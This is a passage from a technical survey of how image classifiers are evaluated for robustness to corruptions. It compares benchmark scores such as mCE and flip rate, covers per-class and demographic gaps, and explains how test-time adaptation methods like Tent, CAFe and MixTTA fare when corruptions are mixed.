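| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 + BN | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.4 | 56.4 | 76.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 62.2 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich emphasise the differences between the scores. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18, but its predictions are more stable by both flip rate and top-5 distance. Its top-5 distance is also almost the same as ResNet-50's, although ResNet-50 has a far better mCE. Batch normalisation improved VGG-19's mCE by 7.3 points but worsened its top-5 distance by 1.9. They conclude that batch normalisation made the network less robust to small perturbations, but the flip rate improved slightly, so the conclusion depends on the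 stability score used.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report the mCE, the flip rate and the top-5 distance for 11 networks. The mCE and the flip rate rank 54 of the 55 possible pairs the same way, all except VGG-19 and ResNet-18. The mCE and the top-5 distance rank 52 pairs the same way. Someone choosing between two networks of that period would nearly always have made the same choice with either benchmark.

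The disagreement over VGG-19 comes mostly from the kinds of change tested. On noise, blur, snow and brightness, which ImageNet-C also includes, the flip rate averages 77.3 for VGG-19 and 76.7 for ResNet-18. On movement, rotation, tilting and scaling, which it doesn't include, the averages are 51 and 67. The mCE predicted stability fairly well under the corruptions it covers but poorly under the other changes.

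Some techniques improved only one of the scores. Two network designs that process a picture at several scales at once lowered the mCE from 76.7 to between 73 and 74 but did not noticeably improve stability. Training a network to give similar outputs for clean and slightly noisy pictures lowered the flip rate from 58 to 57 but raised the mCE at every setting tried. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich see no fundamental trade-off, since larger networks such as ResNeXt-101 did better on both.

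Stability can also be high when accuracy is low. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured both on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. DeiT-B was the least accurate of five networks, at 61.1%, but had the highest average consistency, 0.946 on a scale from 0 to 1. MobileNetV2 was the most accurate, at 65.1%, with a consistency of 0.932. Since more than a third of the predictions were wrong and consistency was so high, many of the wrong predictions must have been stable. The paper warns against comparing consistency across network designs without qualification, because transformers were also more consistent than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

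### A better average with worse results in fog

Average accuracy can improve while accuracy on some corruptions falls steeply. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on worst-case perturbations and two trained on Gaussian noise of up to 0.1 or 0.4. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its average leaves out Gaussian noise.

| Training | Average on CIFAR-10-C | Severest contrast | Severest fog |
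|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 85.7 | 76.6 |
| Worst-case | 80.9 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 19.4 | 38.0 |
| Noise up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 24.0 |

The network with the best average labels fewer than one in five low-contrast pictures correctly, while guessing would get one in ten. Similarly, on ImageNet with the corruptions applied in memory, training on noise raised Inception v3's average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% but lowered its accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% in the most severe fog and from 9.7% to 2.8% at the most severe contrast setting.

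The distance formula does not rule this out, because it concerns Gaussian noise. Noise makes a small change in every direction in the space of images, while lowering the contrast makes a large change in a single direction. A network can come to make fewer errors on noisy copies of an image and still misclassify a low-contrast copy.

For this reason, *VLM-RobustBench* reports not only the average but also the largest drop in accuracy over all 133 configurations and the share of configurations in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, that limit is a drop of eight points. Both figures would reveal the collapse in low contrast, but each drop is an average over questions, so neither identifies the pictures that fail.

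### The weakest class changes with the corruption

Accuracy also differs between classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that networks of different designs tend to do badly on the same classes. They measured how similar the pattern of class accuracies was between networks, with 1 meaning identical, and found a similarity above 0.93 for every pair on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. They attribute the weak classes mainly to the data, since some classes, such as cats and dogs, look alike.

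The weakest class depended on the kind of change, however. A ResNet-56 was least accurate on cats under adversarial perturbations but on dogs under most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy on dogs was especially low under frost and pixelation.

The network was much more accurate on frogs than on any other class in Gaussian noise, because it tended to label noisy images as frogs, including many from other classes. This casts some doubt on Han and colleagues' earlier finding that a ResNet-18 was much more robust to Gaussian noise on frogs than on aeroplanes. If their network also tended to answer "frog" in noise, some of that robustness came from a default answer, as it did when networks still labelled traffic signs correctly after haze had hidden them.

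Training for robustness can widen the accuracy gap between classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 had an average clean accuracy of 92.9%, and its weakest class was about 9 points below that. After training on worst-case perturbations, the average was 78.9% and the weakest class was about 30 points below it. Giving weak classes more weight during this training reduced the gap to about 10 points but lowered the average to 75%.

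Average robustness can also hide differences between demographic groups. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) report in *FairSAM* that corrupted images lower accuracy more for some groups than for others, and that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that improves overall robustness, does not correct this difference.

### Predicting from an image's own copies

A score measured on the image itself can predict what the average over a test set cannot. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from the CLIP and DINO v2 families. Such a model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that a simple classifier can then convert into a label. For each picture, they applied one type of edit at five evenly spaced strengths and found the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings:

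$$R=\min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \lVert f(P(x,k))-c\rVert_2$$

Here *P*(*x*, *k*) is the picture *x* edited at strength *k*, *f* is the model and *c* is the centre of the ball. Every embedding has length 1, so the radius runs from 0, when the edits leave the embedding unchanged, to 1, when they scatter the embeddings evenly in all directions. Computing the score doesn't require a label.

Classification accuracy on the edited images fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the test images and used it to predict accuracy on edited versions of the other half, with small errors. Across the nine types of edit, the average radius and the average loss of accuracy correlated at 0.89 to 0.94. These correlations show that the radius identifies harmful edits, but they are weaker evidence about single images because each comes from only nine pairs of averages.

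The edits were mild by the standards of ImageNet-C, with Gaussian noise of at most 0.10, so accuracy fell only modestly. A CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under glass blur, and the largest DINO v2 model's fell from 86.6% to 82.9%.

Even when stability is averaged over images, which model is more stable depends on the edit. For two models of the same size and design, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

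A small radius does not mean the label is right. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model to keep the embeddings of edited pictures close together. Without the part of the training that preserved the model's original embeddings, the average radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.16%, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With that part, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy stayed at 68.0%.

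### Selecting the pictures whose answers change

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, argue that many test pictures reveal little about robustness because the answer hardly ever changes. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and applied 19 corruption types at five severities. Three small models answered each version. For a question with *K* options, let π with the subscript *k* be the share of the five severities at which a model chose option *k*. The variation in its answers is

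$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\Big)$$

If a model gives the same answer at all five severities, *G* is 0. If it chooses one of four options three times and another twice, *G* is 0.64. Sui and colleagues kept a question only if each of the three models changed its answer under at least one corruption type, which left 1,750 questions. For the other 56%, at least one model's answer never varied with severity. They then favoured questions with more variation and more diverse content to produce the final set, Bench-C, which has 849 questions.

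Across all pairs of clean and corrupted pictures in Bench-C, the accuracy of 13 larger models fell from about 52% to 45%. A right answer became wrong in 12.0% of pairs, and a wrong answer became right in 4.8%. Corruption therefore changed whether the answer was right in 17% of pairs, more than twice the net loss of 7 points. Both kinds of change became more common as severity rose. Mild corruption sometimes raises a model's accuracy because more wrong answers become right than right answers become wrong.

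Sui and colleagues also score changes that leave the answer as it was. Let *C* be the gap between a model's confidence in its answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Let Δ*C* be the rise in this gap after corruption, and Δ*S* the rise in how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. With [*z*]₊ meaning *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, their alignment score is

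$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

If a model's confidence in a right answer drops from 90% to 60%, the score is −0.3, although its accuracy is unchanged. The second term penalises a model whose confidence rises while becoming less reliable, and the third reduces the credit for an improvement accompanied by more uncertainty.

Of the 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on corrupted pictures, 55.2%, and the worst alignment score. It also lost the most accuracy through corruption, 11.5 points, and ranking the models by accuracy lost puts each one within two places of its rank by alignment score. Answers that stayed right had an average alignment score of −0.019, compared with −0.709 for right answers that became wrong. Most of the damage therefore showed up as lost accuracy, although Sui and colleagues interpret Qwen2.5-VL's results as damage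 hidden behind answers that stayed right. The models' ranking changes much more between accuracy on corrupted pictures and accuracy lost through corruption. mCE and relative mCE differ in the same way.

Bench-C can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because its questions were chosen for their unstable answers. It has a larger share of charts, maps and web pages than the original 4,000 questions, and a little blur in these images can hide the detail that a question depends on.

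## What happens when test images carry different corruptions

All 50,000 photographs in each ImageNet-C test set have the same corruption. A classifier that labels each photograph on its own gains nothing from this, but a program that processes many of them before labelling any can detect what they have in common, which is mostly the corruption, and correct for it. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained classifier using the same unlabelled images it has to label. It can raise accuracy a great deal, but much of the gain may disappear when each photograph has a different corruption.

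### Correcting the batch statistics

The simplest method relies on batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 and many other networks use. Each layer of such a network turns a picture into many channels, grids of numbers that respond to different patterns. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's mean from each value and divides the result by the channel's standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. During training, the network computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of pictures and keeps a running average of each. After training, it uses these stored averages for every picture.

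The mean and standard deviation stored from training are wrong for foggy pictures. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training photographs, and fog lowers them to 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 is high for a foggy picture, but normalizing it with the stored figures gives −0.5, so the next layer gets a below-average value instead of a high one. Normalizing with the mean and standard deviation of the foggy pictures gives +1.

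Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored figures in this way without changing any of the network's weights. For small batches, they blended the stored and new figures:

$$w=\frac{n}{n+N},\qquad \bar{\mu}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here μ and σ² with subscript *s* are the stored mean and variance, and those with subscript *t* come from *n* test images. The weight of the test images is *w*, and *N* sets how much the stored values count. If *N* is 16, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and eight images together have a weight of one third.

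The table gives the mCE of several ResNet-50 networks. For the last column, the ordinary network used all 50,000 images of each setting, and the others used 4,096 at a time.

| Training method | No adaptation | Eight pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
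| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

ANT does better than AugMix without adaptation but worse with it, so the choice between them depends on whether the classifier will be able to adapt. For the ordinary network, adapting on 16 to 32 images gave nearly the full benefit. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also found that about 32 images were enough for a large improvement.

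Since the weights stayed the same, the ordinary network must already have been responding to useful patterns in the corrupted images, but its responses were on the wrong scale. Schneider and colleagues conclude that benchmarks like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications, though not all. They recommend publishing scores measured after adaptation alongside the usual ones.

Adapting the statistics lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNeXt-101 from 66.6 to 56.7, but it did not help networks trained on far more pictures. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. The pretraining data probably included many corrupted pictures, as Li and colleagues later argued about networks trained on web collections.

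### Learning from the network's own predictions

Later methods also adjust some of the network's weights. After normalising a channel, a network multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Networks tend to be less confident on corrupted pictures, so Tent, a method from 2020, changes these scales and shifts batch by batch to make the predictions more confident. This needs no labels, because confidence depends only on the network's output.

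A network can become confident by giving every picture the same label. To prevent this, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, added a term that rewards variety in the predictions. They also found that a network adapted with Tent learns little from pictures on which it is already very confident, although those predictions are the most trustworthy. With two classes, Tent's updates are strongest at a confidence of about 82%. With their replacement for Tent's loss, the network keeps learning from the confident pictures.

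When each ImageNet-C setting was tested separately, these methods improved on batch statistics. Adachi and colleagues (2022) found that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 39.1% of the pictures correctly over all 75 settings, which rose to 50.3% with batch statistics and 59.0% with Tent. In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a vision transformer at severity 5 only. It labelled 31.6% of the pictures correctly without adaptation and 65.6% with their best method.

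### Mixing the corruptions

Schneider and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they shuffled all the corruption types and severities together. Correcting the statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9% on the shuffled images, compared with a drop from 60.8% to 49.3% when each corruption type and severity was tested separately.

The channel in the earlier example shows why. If fog lowers its mean from 2 to 1 and noise raises it to 3, a batch that is half foggy and half noisy has a mean of 2, the same as the stored mean. Subtracting 2 corrects neither the foggy images nor the noisy ones.

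Group normalisation doesn't have this problem because it computes its statistics within each picture. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an error of 57.3% on the shuffled pictures, against 60.9% for the adapted network. But the adapted network did better when each corruption setting was tested separately, with an mCE of 62.2 against 72.4.

Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai (2022), in *Covariance-Aware Feature Alignment with Pre-computed Source Statistics for Test-Time Adaptation*, mixed corruptions to reflect a practical case in which a central server receives pictures from many cameras in cities and cars, some foggy, some blurred and some blocky from a slow connection. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with corruption types and severities kept separate, with only the severities mixed, and with both mixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent. BACS combines Tent's approach with averaging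 over several versions of the network, and CAFe is their own method.

| Method | Separate settings | Severities mixed | Types and severities mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.14 | 39.43 | 39.16 |
| Batch statistics | 50.28 | 48.00 | 39.85 |
| Tent | 58.97 | 57.15 | 44.44 |
| BACS | 57.01 | 55.05 | 33.07 |
| CAFe | 60.77 | 59.04 | 48.55 |

Mixing the severities lowered the accuracy of each adaptation method by only about two points, probably because light fog and thick fog shift a network's values in a similar direction. Mixing the types as well removed most of the benefit of adaptation. Tent's gain over the unadapted network fell from 19.8 points to 5.3, and BACS did worse than it, although BACS had gained almost 18 points when the settings were tested separately. The unadapted network's accuracy hardly changed, because it processes each image separately.

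CAFe kept the largest gain, 9.4 points. Before deployment, it records the means of the network's final features on the training images and the correlations between those features. During testing, it adjusts the network until the features of each batch match these statistics. A batch of 256 images is too small to estimate the correlations among 2,048 features, so CAFe divides the features into 128 groups and matches each group separately.

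### The results of 2026

Jung and colleagues worked with networks that do not need batch statistics. Their vision transformer uses layer normalisation, which computes statistics within each image, so other images cannot distort them. But the methods in the next table still learn one set of adjustments from the whole stream of images.

The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5. In the middle column, the pictures arrive one at a time but all have the same corruption, and the network keeps its adjustments from one picture to the next. EATA and SAR skip pictures for which the network's prediction is uncertain, and DeYO favors pictures where the prediction seems to depend on the object's shape.

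| Method | One corruption, in batches | One corruption, one picture at a time | Mixture of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Tent | 51.2 | 51.0 | 16.2 |
| EATA | 61.7 | 47.2 | 56.3 |
| SAR | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| DeYO | 63.8 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| DeYO + MixTTA | 65.6 | 66.2 | 62.5 |

Tent gained almost 20 points on single corruptions but lost 15 on the mixture. Someone who chose it for its results on single corruptions and ran it on a shared server with mixed images would have done better not to adapt the network. SAR did slightly better on the mixture than on single corruptions. DeYO with MixTTA gained only about three points less on the mixture than on single corruptions, keeping 91% of its gain, so the best methods now also work on mixed corruptions.

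MixTTA extends the scales and shifts that Tent adjusts. Jung and colleagues found that corruption changes not only the size of each channel's values but also the correlations between channels, especially in the early layers. Adjusting each channel separately cannot repair these correlations, so they added a small matrix that lets channels influence one another:

$$y=\gamma\odot x+(AB)^{\top}x+\beta$$

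Here *x* holds the normalised values, γ the scales and β the shifts, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The matrix *A* has only four columns and *B* only four rows, which keeps the number of new parameters low. Replacing them with a full matrix made the network's accuracy collapse to 0.1%. The program also weakens whichever direction of adjustment dominates, because unchecked growth in one direction preceded such collapses. The addition increased computing time by about 4%.

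This mixture is still easier to adapt to than many real streams. Without adaptation, accuracy on it is the same as on the single corruptions at severity 5, which suggests that every image in it is severely corrupted, whereas a real server would also receive many clean images.

### Pictures that arrive alone

*REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone taking pictures on a phone on a rainy day. The phone has to label each picture immediately but can learn from earlier ones. Seto and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on one picture at a time, with a single corruption throughout, at severity 5. Accuracy was 30.6% without adaptation, 21.5% with Tent and 37.8% with REALM.

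Tent's average doesn't show how much its results differ between corruptions. It raised accuracy from 28.4% to 49.2% on pixelation, but lowered it from 33.6% to 1.4% in fog. Seto and colleagues traced such failures to early images on which the network's predictions were very uncertain. The network soon began giving every image the same label. EATA avoids this by skipping images with uncertain predictions, but in Seto and colleagues' test on Gaussian noise it learned from only about 10,000 of the 50,000 images. REALM uses all the images and gives the uncertain ones less influence.

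In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) restore the original network after every image, so their method cannot learn from a corruption that several images share, and no image can affect the label of another. They argue that waiting for a batch delays the answer and that combining images from several users may threaten privacy.

The method makes two altered copies of the picture, for example by rotating it or distorting its colours. It estimates the statistics from all three versions and blends them with the stored ones. It tries eight weightings for the blend, keeps the three that give the most confident predictions and takes a majority vote. Trying several weightings matters for clean pictures, because a blend that suits corrupted pictures doesn't suit clean ones.

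At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 20.5% to 25.5%. Tent's accuracy was 0.3% under the same conditions, because the statistics of one picture are a very poor replacement for the stored ones. Adapting to a single picture can therefore help, but much less than adapting to a large set of pictures that share a corruption.

Results on CIFAR-10-C show the trade-off more directly. Continuous adaptation in large batches reached 81.2% accuracy when each corruption came separately, but 67.6% when all 15 types were mixed. The single-image method reached 73.1%, which mixing can't change because the method handles each image independently. It was therefore less accurate than continuous adaptation on separate corruptions but more accurate on mixed ones.

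### Fixed cameras and shared servers

A camera above a motorway in fog takes thousands of pictures with much the same defect. Schneider and colleagues mention similar cases, such as a hospital's imaging equipment and a factory camera with dirt on its lens. In these cases, testing one corruption at a time is realistic, and the usual score without adaptation understates how well a classifier could do. For a server that receives pictures from thousands of unrelated phones, the same test greatly overstates how well methods like Tent would work.

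Each way of presenting the pictures supports a different claim:

| How the pictures arrive | What a good score is evidence for |
|---|---|
| In any order, with no adaptation | The classifier copes with corrupted pictures whatever else arrives with them |
| In batches with one corruption and many classes | It will work well on a steady source once it has seen some pictures from it |
| One at a time with one corruption, keeping the adjustments | It will improve while one device is in use under constant conditions |
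| With all the corruptions mixed | It suits a server with many sources |
| One at a time, restoring the network after each | It can correct for a corruption from a single picture |

Researchers now often use several of these tests. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls batches with a single corruption the "mild" scenario and uses "wild" for mixed corruptions, single images and a changing balance of classes. *IMSE* (2026) adds tests in which the corruption changes without warning. In one of them, it changes gradually over 135 stages, nine for each corruption type.

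The mix of classes matters even for a fixed camera. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, point out that a car's camera records mostly other cars on a motorway, but also pedestrians and bicycles in a city. If nearly every picture in a batch shows a car, the batch's statistics reflect cars as well as fog, and correcting for them can remove information that the network needs. Most existing methods did much worse when pictures of the same class came close together. Their method keeps a store of 64 pictures, balanced by predicted class, and learns from those. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 17.6% with the classes shuffled and 21.1% with them grouped in time. Schneider and colleagues shuffled their test pictures for the same reason, so their gains apply to a fixed camera only if it records a good mixture of objects.

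A network that adapts to each batch may label the same photograph of the white boat correctly among other foggy pictures and wrongly among noisy ones. The failure rate defined earlier does not cover this case, because it assumes that a classifier's answer depends only on the photograph and its corruption. To give the photograph a failure rate, a tester would have to place it in many batches like those expected in use and count how often the label is wrong.
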